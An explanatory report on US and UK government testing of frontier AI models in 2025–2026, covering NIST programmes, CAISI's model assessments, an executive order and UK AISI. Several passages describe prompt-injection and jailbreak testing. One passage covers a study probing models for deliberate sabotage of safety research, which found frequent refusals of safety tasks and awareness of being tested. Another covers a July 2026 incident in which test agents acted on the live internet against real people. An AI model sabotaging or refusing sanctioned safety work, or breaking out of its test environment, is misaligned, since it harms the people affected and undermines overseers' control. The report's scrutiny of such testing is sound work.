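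The example model's genome score of 0.56 is worse than guessing. The score is the average of two error rates, the share of correct items that the model rejects and the share of incorrect items that it accepts. A model that accepts everything has error rates of 0% and 100%, so it scores 0.5, as does a coin toss. The range is too narrow for bad luck to be a likely explanation for the example model's result. Reversing all its answers would have improved the score to 0.44.

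The public safety score, like a pass mark for benefit claims, depends on the weight given to each of the two kinds of error, and a fire service might choose different weights from a shopping centre. A policy choice can therefore affect which model scores better, even in a test without a pass mark.

These results are mainly a trial of the system. The example is an open model from autumn 2025, so its scores are a poor guide to what current models can do. NIST also warns against expecting similar performance on new data or tasks.

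NIST (2026) plans to expand AITE in four phases to hundreds of tasks, with full automation and enough security for sensitive but unclassified government data. A benefits agency could then supply old claims as a private dataset and find out how leading models handle them, without having to build its own laboratory. But the phases have no timetable, and in the early ones NIST will choose data providers partly by how easy their tests are to add.

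Voluntary entry has worked in face recognition because a good NIST score helps to sell the product. The largest AI companies may not need one. NIST intends to include open models as well as those that companies submit, but the developer of a closed model that does badly on private tests can stay out.

### ARIA

NIST's Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI programme (ARIA) tests whole applications and the way people use them. In its pilot, five organisations submitted seven applications for three scenarios (Amironesei, Godil and colleagues, 2025, *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)*). The scenarios involved a television chatbot, a meal-planning chatbot and a travel planner. Red teamers tried to make the travel planner confidently state false information, such as directions for driving from San Diego to Honolulu.

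People had to read and judge 508 conversations, and in 111 of 964 risk judgements the annotator could not tell whether the application had broken its rules. Some of the tests were very small. The meal planner looked much riskier on fixed prompts than with real users, but its fixed-prompt score came from only eight prompts, all about a July 4th meal of hamburgers and hot dogs. NIST cautions that the example scores for different applications are not comparable, so a buyer could not use them to choose a product.

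The pilot's main product was a method for evaluating AI. NIST's *ARIA Pilot Evaluation Plan* (2024) listed guidelines, tools and ways of measuring among the possible long-term results. By March 2026, NIST was describing ARIA as a source of materials for organisations to evaluate their own systems (NIST, 2026), and in September 2026 it published a manual for planning such evaluations. An agency can use the manual to plan an ARIA-style test of its benefits chatbot, but it will have to recruit the testers and read the conversations itself, or pay someone else to do so.

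## US government testing of the most advanced models

CAISSI, NIST's centre for frontier models, tests systems from OpenAI, Anthropic and other leading developers, often before public release. The companies take part voluntarily, and CAISSI cannot block a release. In June 2026, however, the Commerce Department, which CAISSI is part of, used export controls to force Anthropic to take two models offline. CAISSI's tests seem to have had little influence on that decision.

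### From the AI Safety Institute to CAISSI

According to Mitchell's *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (2026), the Commerce Department created the centre as the US AI Safety Institute in November 2023, on President Biden's instructions. In 2024 the institute made agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that gave it access to their major new models before and after release. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that these agreements did not provide for public transparency about the tests or cover every frontier developer.

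President Trump revoked Biden's main AI order in January 2025, and the institute expected cuts from the Department of Government Efficiency, Elon Musk's cost-cutting team. It was especially vulnerable because most of its staff were on probation. Axios' *Elon Musk deal with AI safety office persists amid DOGE scrutiny* (2025) reports that the institute survived with help from Congress and the technology industry. Musk's own AI company, xAI, had signed an agreement to work with it.

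In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and complained of "censorship and regulations" imposed in the name of national security. The centre continued testing models, and that September NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reported that models from the Chinese company DeepSeek lagged behind American ones in performance, cost, security and adoption. The centre's present name dates from autumn 2026, when Trump ordered the executive branch to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence", according to Open Magazine's *Trump Announces 'Super Intelligence Force' to Coordinate US AI Policy* (2026).

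On May 5, 2026 the centre announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. It had also renegotiated its two 2024 agreements to match the Trump administration's priorities. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) called this a sharp change for an administration that had put rapid innovation first. Later that month the Commerce Department removed the section of its website about the three new agreements without explanation, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*.

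### How a test runs

A test starts when a developer gives CAISI access to a model. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* explains that, for tests of dangerous skills, the developer frequently supplies a version with its safeguards reduced or removed. The ordinary version may refuse to plan a cyberattack even though it is able to. A user who bypasses the refusal, or a thief who steals the model, could still use that ability.

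CAISI leads the unclassified tests, which focus on cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. The agreements also allow testing in classified settings. Evaluators from other agencies may take part and regularly give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of government experts on AI and national security that CAISI convenes.

CAISI shares information with the developer, which decides whether to change the product. The evaluations have no pass mark, and Transformer notes that neither the companies nor other federal agencies have any legal duty to listen to CAISI. By May 2026 the centre had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models, but it has published only a handful.

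Test results depend heavily on how hard the evaluators push the model. When CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026, it limited how much text the model could read and write on each task. The limit was one million tokens (word fragments, weighted by type) for a hacking puzzle and 500,000 for a software repair. Using the same limit for every model makes comparisons fairer, but an attacker with more money could let the model work for longer. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro* (2026) acknowledges that CAISI's scores on one software benchmark tend to be lower than other evaluators', probably because of its budgets, instructions and tools.

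### The assessment of GLM-5.2

The most detailed recent example of CAISI's work is its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026). Z.ai, a Beijing company, released GLM-5.2 on June 16, 2026 as an open-weight model, meaning anyone can download and run it. CAISI ran the model on its own cloud servers, so it did not need Z.ai's cooperation. It first reproduced two of Z.ai's published scores to check that it had set the model up correctly. It also used Z.ai's recommended prompt for mathematics, without which the scores would have been 5–10% lower.

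These are some of the scores, in per cent, with three American models for comparison. Mythos Preview and Opus 4.8 are Anthropic's, and GPT-5.5 is OpenAI's.

| Benchmark | Task | GLM-5.2 | Mythos Preview | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | Turn known flaws in part of the Chrome browser into attacks | 21.4 | 57.2 | 38.1 | 40.7 |
| CTF-Archive Diamond | Solve hard hacking puzzles | 39.3 | 65.6 | 48.4 | 70.5 |
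| PortBench | Rewrite a program in another programming language | 41.7 | 80.1 | 60.7 | 78.0 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Repair faults in real software | 75.3 | 89.6 | 87.1 | 81.0 |
| GPQA Diamond | Answer graduate-level science questions | 91.4 | 92.9 | 90.9 | 95.5 |
| OTIS AIME 2025 | Solve advanced high school mathematics problems | 98.6 | 99.5 | 97.1 | 100.0 |

All the models score near the top on the science and mathematics tests, so those tests barely separate them. The gaps are widest on the hacking tests and on PortBench, a private test that CAISSI wrote. Z.ai had placed GLM-5.2 between Anthropic's Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 on coding, but on PortBench it did much worse than the older Opus 4.6, which scored 60%.

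DeepSeek V4 Pro showed a similar pattern. On the benchmarks that DeepSeek chose to report, it matched American models released about two months earlier. On CAISI's benchmarks, which CAISI had chosen before seeing any results, it lagged by about eight months. An agency that relied on either company's own figures would have overestimated its model. This is the best evidence so far that a government laboratory with private test data can tell buyers something new.

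To combine many benchmarks into one figure, CAISSI uses a method from school examinations called item response theory. It treats each model as a pupil with an ability θ and each task as an exam question with a difficulty δ. The chance that the model solves the task is:

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty has a 50% chance of solving it. A computer finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the results, and CAISI converts the abilities to a scale on which 400 extra points multiply the odds of success by ten. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. The 460-point gap multiplies the odds by 10^(460/400), or about 14. On a task that GPT-5.5 has a 50% chance of solving, DeepSeek V4 Pro would succeed about one time in 15.

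A single figure for a model's overall ability can obscure the skill that matters most for security. GLM-5.2 was similar in overall ability to an American model released six months earlier, but its hacking ability matched that of Opus 4.6, released only four months earlier.

CAISSI also tested whether outsiders could hijack GLM-5.2 by hiding instructions in the emails, calendar entries and documents it reads. None of 31 publicly known attacks worked. CAISSI then used an automated system to invent attacks tailored to each model. GLM-5.2 resisted these longer than the other open-weight models did, but not as long as the American closed ones.

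The results on safeguards were less reassuring. GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 openly malicious requests about hacking, even when CAISSI used "jailbreaks", prompts designed to defeat a model's safeguards. But it never refused any of ten ExploitBench tasks, which required it to build working attacks but included no statement of bad intent. It also answered sensitive biology questions more often and in more detail than the American models did.

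Some of these tests were so small that a model could refuse all 30 requests and still comply with up to about 10% of similar ones. CAISI did not check whether the biology answers were correct, so a model that confidently gave wrong answers could look more dangerous than it was. On the other hand, anyone who downloads an open-weight model can remove its refusals, so the tests measure only how easy it is to misuse GLM-5.2 through prompts.

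The assessment could not have prevented the model's release because Z.ai had already put it online. NIST published the results a month after the release.

### A chemistry test made with Scale AI

CAISSI also develops tests with companies. In October 2026 Scale AI, which builds evaluations for governments and businesses, published a chemistry benchmark called DualChem under a research agreement dating from February 2025. The government chose the subject. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) describes 600 questions on designing molecules, making substances and managing information. The answer to each, such as how to synthesise a protein, could be used for good or harm. Earlier chemistry benchmarks had concentrated on openly harmful requests.

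Scale tested about 30 frontier models. They typically answered about half the questions correctly, and the best reached about 67%. Their judgements of how dangerous a question was often differed from the experts'. Models usually answered even when they recognised that a question could have a harmful use. The researchers expected models to refuse more often when the risk was high and the benefit low, but found no such relationship. GLM-5.2's readiness to build attacks when nobody mentioned a bad motive may be a similar weakness.

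A score of 67% does not show how much danger the model creates, because chemists doing legitimate work need the same answers. Madhu Sehwag, Scale's research lead, said the team wanted to study how much a novice could gain from a model. A question set cannot measure that directly. In biology, written tests and a laboratory trial gave very different impressions of how much models helped novices.

The test questions are kept secret, but Scale also works for private companies, so CAISI has to trust Scale to keep them from its other clients. Scale also has a commercial interest in more such work. Its head of policy, Max Fenkell, said it could build tests like this "over and over again" in any field the government cares about, while leaving policy decisions to officials.

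### Budget, staff and leadership

CAISI has about $15 million for 2026. According to Transformer, Congress appropriated $10 million, and the Technology Modernization Fund, a federal fund for improving government technology, lent another $10 million over two years, half of which counts towards the 2026 total. Without the loan, the centre would have the same $10 million that a group of senators requested in January 2024 to help set it up, as VentureBeat's *Biden appoints AI Safety Institute leaders as NIST funding concerns linger* reported.

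$15 million would pay about 55 NIST employees at the Congressional Budget Office's estimate of $270,000 each per year, leaving nothing for computing. According to Transformer, UK AISI has almost six times as much money as CAISI and more than three times as many staff. CAISI nevertheless has a strong technical reputation in Washington. Its head of AI safety is Paul Christiano, who once led model alignment work at OpenAI.

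In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former researcher at OpenAI and Anthropic, to direct the centre, then replaced Burns with Chris Fall, who had run the Energy Department's Office of Science in the first Trump administration. Axios and Transformer report that Burns held the job for four days. According to Mitchell, the department changed its mind while Burns was still completing the formalities of joining. Both accounts may describe the same few days.

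The reasons for Burns's removal are also in dispute. The Commerce Department said only that it had decided to move in a different direction. Transformer reports that the White House intervened, partly out of hostility to Anthropic, which had refused the Pentagon unrestricted use of its technology. The Pentagon had responded by declaring the company a supply-chain risk. Burns had recently worked for Anthropic, which could have created a conflict of interest when testing its models. But if the White House removed Burns because of its quarrel with the company, that raises doubts about the centre's political independence.

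### Executive Order 14409

On June 2, 2026, Trump signed an order that gave the lead in one kind of frontier testing to the National Security Agency (NSA), which collects foreign intelligence and protects the government's most sensitive networks. The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), gave the Treasury, the NSA and the cybersecurity agency CISA 60 days to create two things. They had to consult NIST, but it did not share the lead.

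The first is a classified process for measuring how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks. The agencies set a threshold, and the NSA's director decides which models meet it and count as "covered frontier models". The director must consult other officials but does not need their agreement.

The second is a voluntary framework for developers. A company finishing a model that is unusually good at finding flaws in software, for example, can ask the government whether the model meets the threshold. If it does, the company can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "trusted partners", such as firms that run critical infrastructure. The company and the government choose these partners together, and the partners can use the model to strengthen their defences before the public release, which may come much later. An earlier draft reportedly allowed 90 days of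 government access, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*.

The order states that nothing in this part authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. A company can skip the whole process. But the clause limits only that part of the order and does not remove powers the government has under other laws.

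According to the Congressional Research Service, the arrangement could fail if developers decline to take part, the definition of a covered model is too narrow, or the review is too short to find the risks. The service also says that storing sensitive details about models in government systems could attract hackers. The order does not define a covered model and provides no new money. It also leaves out biological and chemical weapons, so CAISI's own agreements remain the main way to test for those risks before release.

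Three days later Trump signed a memorandum telling the national security agencies to work with industry to make the most advanced models widely available to their staff. The NSA is part of the Defense Department, so the department that assesses these models also wants to use them. The NSA was already using Mythos Preview in April, according to an Axios report that Mitchell cites. In product-safety terms, the NSA is closer to a second party, which assesses products as a customer, than to an independent third party.

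### The halt to public reports

A week after the order, the Wall Street Journal reported that administration officials had told CAISSI to pause its public reports on models while they put the order into effect. According to Gizmodo's summary of the story, those officials included Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director. CAISSI could still test models and share the results within the government. Some officials thought the order had given a new group work that CAISSI was already doing. OpenAI, one of the companies whose models CAISSI tests, had called for a stronger CAISSI the week before.

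The halt was short or incomplete. On July 17 NIST published the GLM-5.2 results in *CAISI Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026). CAISI and UK AISI then released a joint assessment of the hacking abilities of Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes the open-weight release as upcoming, so this test at least gave defenders some warning before anyone could download the model.

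NIST later added an entry on Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, to its list of the centre's publications, along with the guidance on incidents and the draft on uplift studies. Every individual model on the list for 2025 and 2026 is Chinese. Either the administration lifted the halt after a few weeks, or it never meant to stop reports on foreign models.

CAISI still publishes some results for American models. Its assessment of GLM-5.2, a Chinese model, includes scores for Mythos Preview, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, and shows that Mythos Preview was much better than Opus 4.8 at attacking a browser. For the capability tests, CAISI used versions without the outer layer of safeguards that the companies add. There is no matching public assessment of the American models' safeguards before release, though one would be more useful to somebody deciding whether to trust those models.

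### The decisions on Mythos, Fable and GPT-5.6

Anthropic announced in April 2026 that its Mythos model was too good at finding and exploiting security flaws for a public release, KQ2 reports. It gave access to only about 40 organisations. In June it released Fable, a public version with additional safeguards. Officials worried that users could get around the safeguards, and within days the Commerce Department imposed export controls, which normally restrict the transfer of sensitive technology to foreigners. Anthropic then had to withdraw both models.

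In PBS News' *Anthropic disables new AI model after White House security directive*, Amrith Ramkumar of the Wall Street Journal called the directive the first known case of the government telling a leading AI company that its models were unsafe for the public and had to be shut off. The directive came less than two weeks after Trump signed an order ruling out mandatory licensing.

CAISI seems to have tested the model a few days before it went offline, and Fall reportedly received a briefing on its abilities. But Transformer reports that CAISI's evaluations had little influence on the decision. It attributes the decision to a struggle among people close to the president, including Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, White House chief of staff Susie Wiles, former AI adviser David Sacks and several business leaders.

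Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) reports that Amazon took its concerns about the safety of Anthropic's models to Bessent, who does not directly oversee AI testing. Fall discussed technical questions with the company and other officials on the Monday after the White House first acted. But it was Bessent and Wiles who pressured the Commerce Department to help restore access, according to Transformer.

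The White House also put pressure on OpenAI, asking it to limit its most advanced model to government-approved partners, according to KQ2. The request was not binding, but OpenAI would have found it hard to ignore after what had happened to Anthropic. Transformer reports that the administration delayed GPT-5.6 and then approved it, with CAISSI again playing only a minor role.

Most of this comes from unnamed sources, and CAISI has not published its tests of these models. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether the results supported the ban, contradicted it or arrived too late. The government also published no pass mark, so another developer could not know how secure its safeguards would have to be to avoid a similar ban.

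The episode could make developers more or less willing to volunteer their models for testing. A developer may hesitate to hand over a model with its safeguards removed if the same department can use export controls against it a few days later. Or it may decide that cooperating early is the best protection against a sudden ban. The Congressional Research Service suggests that Congress consider how the action against Anthropic will affect companies' compliance with the order.

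### The unpublished framework

The administration finished the voluntary framework by its deadline at the start of August. It covers only hacking abilities, according to Stanciuc's *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (2026). Officials then told a few technology companies that they would not publish it, but they also planned a public event to promote it.

Semafor's *White House's AI framework close hold fuels industry concerns* reports an objection from industry that companies that have not seen the framework may not volunteer, because they do not know what they would be agreeing to. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, called the framework a "de facto licensing regime". Officials had largely left developers of open-source models out of the preview. Stan's *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (2026) argues that keeping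 the framework secret favours the large companies that have read it, and reports that groups on the left and right want the government to publish it.

The list of participants is also secret. In August the NSA's deputy director said the agency wanted access to "all" models but did not say which companies had joined, according to DiMolfetta's *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says* (2026). CBS News (2026) reported that the framework was still unpublished on September 10.

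The lawsuit by Protect Democracy, which Hale described when the group filed it, has produced very little. In mid-September the government handed over 132 pages, most of them blacked out. Marcus's *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (2026) reports that the pages show Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Ethan Klein, the government's chief technology officer, took part in the discussions, but contain almost nothing about the tests. Deana El-Mallawany, the group's lead lawyer, told Marcus that such secrecy was "fertile ground for corruption and autocratic abuse" and led to avoidable mistakes. The Information reported that the White House later refused to produce key documents, so the framework's criteria remain unknown.

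### Secrecy, expertise and a second opinion

Test questions have to stay secret, and publishing a report on how an unreleased model broke into a piece of software could help attackers before anyone fixed the flaw. The NSA also has advantages in this field because it both breaks into foreign computer networks and defends American ones.

Senator Ted Budd, a North Carolina Republican, accepts much of this case but wants CAISSI to keep publishing. In a June 26 letter to Cairncross and Kratsios (Senator Budd's office, 2026), he praised the NSA's "world-class cybersecurity expertise" and asked the administration to let the agency work with CAISSI. Budd argued that open findings help other researchers, and that CAISSI's reports on DeepSeek had helped businesses avoid unsafe Chinese models. He asked for publication "to the extent possible", which would allow dangerous details to be withheld.

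The arguments for secrecy are strongest for the test questions and unrepaired flaws, and weaker for the threshold, the procedure and the names of participating companies. The government could describe in general terms how capable a model must be to qualify without revealing the exact test. However, if the threshold were published, a developer might adjust a model to score just below it during the review.

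The Federation of American Scientists objects to how much authority the order gives the NSA's director, who helps set the standard and then decides which models meet it. No outside expert can catch a mistake. In an October 2026 article, the Federation proposes that the Defense Department appoint federally funded research centres as independent assessors. Its candidates include MIT Lincoln Laboratory, the Software Engineering Institute and centres run by MITRE and the Institute for Defense Analyses. They already have secure buildings and qualified staff, and they do not depend on money from AI developers because their agreements with the government restrict outside work.

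Federal agencies would still make the final decision. The Federation compares this with FedRAMP, the government's programme for authorising cloud services. It admits that an extra assessor would take time and money but considers both manageable. Time may be the harder problem, since the whole review lasts at most 30 days.

The proposal would also do more to make testing independent of developers than of the government. The Defense Department, which includes the NSA, would choose the assessors and already has contracts with them. A centre that depended on the department for income might be reluctant to contradict the NSA's director. Its findings could also remain classified, so the public would have to trust two bodies instead of one.

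The Federation also recommends that NIST publish the criteria for becoming a trusted partner. Early access to a powerful model is valuable, but a hospital group or a bank currently cannot find out how to qualify for it. NIST could publish the criteria without revealing anything about the tests.

### White House influence and a bill in Congress

In early October Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal AI policy and the government's dealings with industry and public groups. The announcement followed a meeting with the heads of the largest AI companies, according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* (2026). A coordinator might have helped in June, when many officials were competing to influence the decision on Anthropic, but the new force does not by itself give CAISSI's test results more weight.

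A month later, the Associated Press reported that CAISI officials had been asked to report informally to a White House office (*AP sources*, carried by PBS News, 2026). The story relies on unnamed sources. If it is right, the president's aides may pressure staff who find a serious problem in a favoured company's model, or no problem in a disfavoured one's. Informal reporting would also leave Congress with fewer records to examine. The Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) had argued in June that the administration's openness to outside interests undermined trust in its ability to oversee AI.

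The AI Security and Innovation Act, which the House Science Committee considered in late June, would write CAISSI and its duties into law. The administration now sets those duties and can change them at any time. The bill would also raise the centre's authorised funding to $20 million, enough for about 74 employees at NIST's average cost. Some members wanted funding much closer to the $100 million in the draft Great American AI Act, but a House spending rule prevented them from offering their amendments.

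The bill also calls for a study of whether CAISSI needs more power and whether it should move from NIST to another part of the Commerce Department or become a separate agency within the department. Some lawmakers have discussed moving CAISSI to the Energy, Defense or State Department, because Commerce's main mission is to promote economic growth. The Energy Department has supercomputers and experience with national security, but it too has agreements with AI companies.

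A law would make CAISSI harder to abolish and might help it recruit. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI, a research organisation, expects that the extra money would let CAISSI do its present work "a little bit better, and a little bit more". But the bill would leave testing voluntary, and CAISSI would still have no power to refuse a model. The bill will lapse when this Congress ends in January 2027 unless it becomes law first.

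## The UK AI Security Institute

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) is a British government research body that tests frontier models, often before developers release them. It has far more money than CAISSI but no more legal power. It cannot demand access to a model, block its release or make a developer fix a fault. The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) states that the institute "is not a regulator" and that its work has relied on voluntary cooperation.

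Developers seem to take notice of the institute. The system cards (technical documents published with a model) for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's Mythos and Fable list multiple vulnerabilities that UK AISI found. They list none from CAISI, according to Transformer.

### From safety to security

The institute grew out of commitments from the first AI safety summit, at Bletchley Park in 2023, according to *Artificial intelligence update* (Narayan, 2026), a statement to Parliament by Britain's AI minister. It was called the AI Safety Institute until the government renamed it in February 2025.

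A minister told MPs that the new name better reflected what the staff had always worked on, such as the use of AI to make chemical and biological weapons, carry out cyberattacks or commit fraud. Their work did not centre on freedom of speech or on "deciding what counts as bias and discrimination", according to the debate record republished by Parallel Parliament (2025). Other teams in the same department dealt with bias.

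In July 2026 the new prime minister, Andy Burnham, broke up that department, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. *Machinery of Government changes* (Cabinet Office, 2026) announced that the institute would move to the Cabinet Office, which supports the prime minister. The Cabinet Office also took charge of spreading AI across the civil service, so it now both promotes AI to officials and houses the government's best AI testers. This overlap matters little while the institute tests models for national security risks, but would matter much more if the institute began to test the chatbots that the Cabinet Office wants other departments to use.

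### Money, staff and computing

According to its website, UK AISI has £66 million per financial year and more than 100 technical staff, plus policy, operations and strategy teams. It has priority access to more than £1.5 billion of publicly funded computing, which it shares with other researchers.

Transformer reported that the institute had almost six times CAISSI's funding and more than three times its staff. A rough check confirms the funding claim. Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* put £120 million at $161 million in October 2026. At that rate, £66 million is about $89 million, or 5.9 times CAISSI's $15 million.

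The claim about staff is plausible but harder to confirm, because CAISSI appears to have no official headcount. Its budget would pay for at most about 55 people at NIST's average cost per employee. If UK AISI has only slightly more than 100 staff in total, the ratio holds only if CAISSI has about 33 or fewer. Counting UK AISI's non-technical teams makes the ratio easier to reach.

The gap is likely to widen. In October 2026 HM Treasury announced an additional £120 million for the institute, partly to develop technical standards (*Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI*, 2026). Spreading that over three years, for example, would raise the annual budget to about £106 million.

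Because the Treasury funds it, the institute has no commercial reason to please the companies it tests, though it needs their goodwill for access to their models. The October package also included a new AI biosecurity laboratory, which OpenAI and Anthropic will support with up to £200 million in credits for using their models. The laboratory is separate from UK AISI, but the British government will accept large gifts from two companies whose products its institute examines.

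### How the institute tests a model

The institute first negotiates access with developers. The British government has memoranda of understanding with Anthropic, OpenAI and the Canadian developer Cohere, and all three include commitments to work with the institute, according to AISI. A research partnership with Google DeepMind covers shared data and joint publications. In 2026 Microsoft announced partnerships with the British institute and the American CAISI in *Advancing AI evaluation with the Center for AI Standards (US) and Innovation*.

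These arrangements followed a poor start. In 2024 a committee of MPs found that the institute had been unable to test some developers' models before release, although companies had agreed at Bletchley Park to such tests. Rowe reports in *MPs on AI* that the committee wanted the next government to name the developers that had refused.

Next, the testers measure what the model can do. For cyber tests, they have given the model access to the open internet and switched off some of its safety filters, because a determined attacker would have similar tools. They also run the same task many times. The institute publishes many of its evaluation tools, including Inspect, a software package that other laboratories can use and extend.

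The institute tests safeguards separately from capabilities, by trying to defeat the model's protections with jailbreaks. The capability result matters most if outsiders could obtain the model's weights. If people can reach the model only through the company's website, a dangerous skill may be tolerable if the safeguards are strong enough. The institute also studies alignment, meaning how reliably a model behaves as its developer intended.

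The institute then gives its findings to the developer. It describes its role as supporting companies' "safety-related decisions", which leaves those decisions with the companies. The system cards for GPT-5.6, Mythos and Fable are good evidence that the findings reach the people building the models. But the developer writes the card, and can list a vulnerability there without having fully repaired it.

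Finally, the institute publishes some individual results and also pools them. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* draws on two years of tests that began in November 2023. Pooled results help ministers see where the technology is going, but they are much less useful to an official who must soon choose between two products.

### What its tests have found

The trends report covers more than 30 frontier models. According to MLex, a regulatory news service, the institute found that models far surpassed experts with PhDs in some aspects of chemistry and biology. Testers could still jailbreak every model, though it took them much longer than before. A certifier that required "no successful jailbreak" would have failed every model, so a usable standard would have to specify how many hours of expert effort the safeguards must withstand.

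Hacking ability has improved especially fast. In May 2026 the institute published results showing that the length of the cyber tasks that models could reliably complete had doubled every five months since late 2024. (Evaluators normally measure length by the time a human expert would need.) At that rate the length grows in a year by a factor of:

2^(12/5) ≈ 5.3

On this trend, if the best models could complete a one-hour task, those a year later would complete tasks of more than five hours. Narayan told Parliament that the most recent models had substantially exceeded the trend. A laboratory therefore has to keep writing longer tests, which cost more to build and run. A certificate based on last year's tasks would provide little evidence of what this year's model can do.

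In April 2026 Souly, Kirk and colleagues at the institute published an alignment test of four models. They looked for sabotage, in which a model asked to help with AI safety research deliberately does the work badly. They confirmed no cases, according to the website Nexairi Mentis. But two Anthropic models, Sonnet 4.5 and a preview version of Opus 4.5, frequently refused safety-related tasks. A refusal is safer than secret sabotage, but it gives testers no evidence of what the model would have done had it accepted the task.

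The preview of Opus 4.5 also showed less unprompted awareness than Sonnet 4.5 that it was being tested. This could make its good behaviour more convincing, but the model may have noticed just as often and mentioned it less.

Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 on July 16, 2026 and planned to publish its weights by July 27. The UK AI Security Institute and CAISI assessed the model jointly and published preliminary findings on July 23, a week after its release. Their tests included ExploitBench, which CAISI had also used on GLM-5.2. NIST published the success rates of Kimi K3 and other models with 95% confidence intervals.

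CAISSI's own assessment of GLM-5.2 had appeared a month after that model's release. The joint work took a week, but it covered only cyber capabilities, so the comparison does not prove that cooperation saved time. Defenders had at most four days before the planned release of the weights, which no government can recall once people have downloaded them.

### The accident of July 2026

On July 28, 2026, five days after the Kimi K3 findings, the institute's security team noticed unusual data leaving its research systems. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, testers had run the same hacking challenge 122 times across several models. In 10 of those runs, an agent took action on the live internet against real people and organisations.

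The institute contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it and published an account a week later. The agents had already been active before anyone noticed, and the institute called their activity "sustained". Narayan told Parliament that existing security practices and comprehensive monitoring would almost certainly have prevented this incident and similar ones at OpenAI and Anthropic. This is a serious criticism of a government laboratory, because the practices he meant include advice from Britain's own National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC).

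The institute paused its riskiest cyber tests and resumed most of its evaluation work about two months later. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes three changes the institute made with the NCSC's help: tighter controls on internet access, live monitoring of tests, and a review of how it designs tests and their environments. Two months is a long time when AI abilities double every five months. If the law had required a government test before each release, the pause would have forced ministers to choose between delaying every new model and waiving the test.

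### The American request of September 2026

The institute's access also depends on the US government, because most of the leading developers are American. In September 2026 the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with UK AISI until American agencies had tested them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, according to a Politico report summarised in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026). A British official confirmed the request to Bloomberg.

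A senior US official gave Politico two reasons: the government wanted to make sure American systems were secure before companies shared the models with partners, and "they're American companies". The official said this had been the policy for every new frontier model. The vulnerabilities in the system cards show that UK AISI had tested several American models earlier in the year, but they don't show which government tested them first.

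Anthropic appears to have complied. It did not give the institute Mythos 5.1, which it had made available only to a group of American organisations, and said it was working with the US government to widen access. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reports that this was the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit a model. The institute's director, Henry de Zoete, acknowledged that the institute lacked access.

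Testing in sequence has a reasonable security rationale. Sharing a model that can find flaws in government networks is dangerous until those flaws are repaired, and each new holder is another place from which the model could leak. But a second laboratory is most useful when it tests the model before release, while the developer can still change it. Judging by the system cards, the British testers had also found problems that CAISSI had either missed or not persuaded the companies to publish.

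On October 11 the Telegraph reported that the Trump administration had already reversed the request and that American developers could again give the institute early access. The Straits Times carried the Reuters version of the story, *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). Reuters had received no immediate reply from the companies or Trump's representatives. Neither the request nor the reversal changed the law, so the White House could make the same request about the next model.

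### What the institute leaves out

UK AISI does not certify that models are safe, so a developer that advertised one of its tests as a seal of approval would be misusing it. The institute also doubts that anyone could yet certify future systems. In November 2026 it warned that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof they will work for more powerful systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026).

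Its remit also leaves out most of the ways AI goes wrong in public services. The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) describes AI that profiles prisoners in ways that disproportionately affect Black and minority ethnic people, and AI that flags workers for disciplinary action without reasonable cause. The committee found the law "patchy and confused", with many regulators and no single body to coordinate them. The institute's website does not list the accuracy or fairness of official decisions among its research areas. The closest are its studies of how AI might influence people's views and how society can adapt as critical sectors adopt AI.

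Security and everyday harm overlap more than the change of name suggests. Burnham told a parliamentary committee in November that there was evidence AI had assisted a cyberattack on the Department for Work and Pensions, which pays Britain's benefits. Research on AI hacking could help protect claimants' records there, but it would not show whether a system that advises caseworkers was refusing the wrong people.

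### Proposals for legal powers

Ministers previously planned to make companies' voluntary safety commitments binding and turn the institute into an arm's-length body, with some distance from ministers, according to media reports cited in the Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right*. Parliament has not passed a law to do this, and the 2026 reorganisation instead moved the institute closer to the prime minister.

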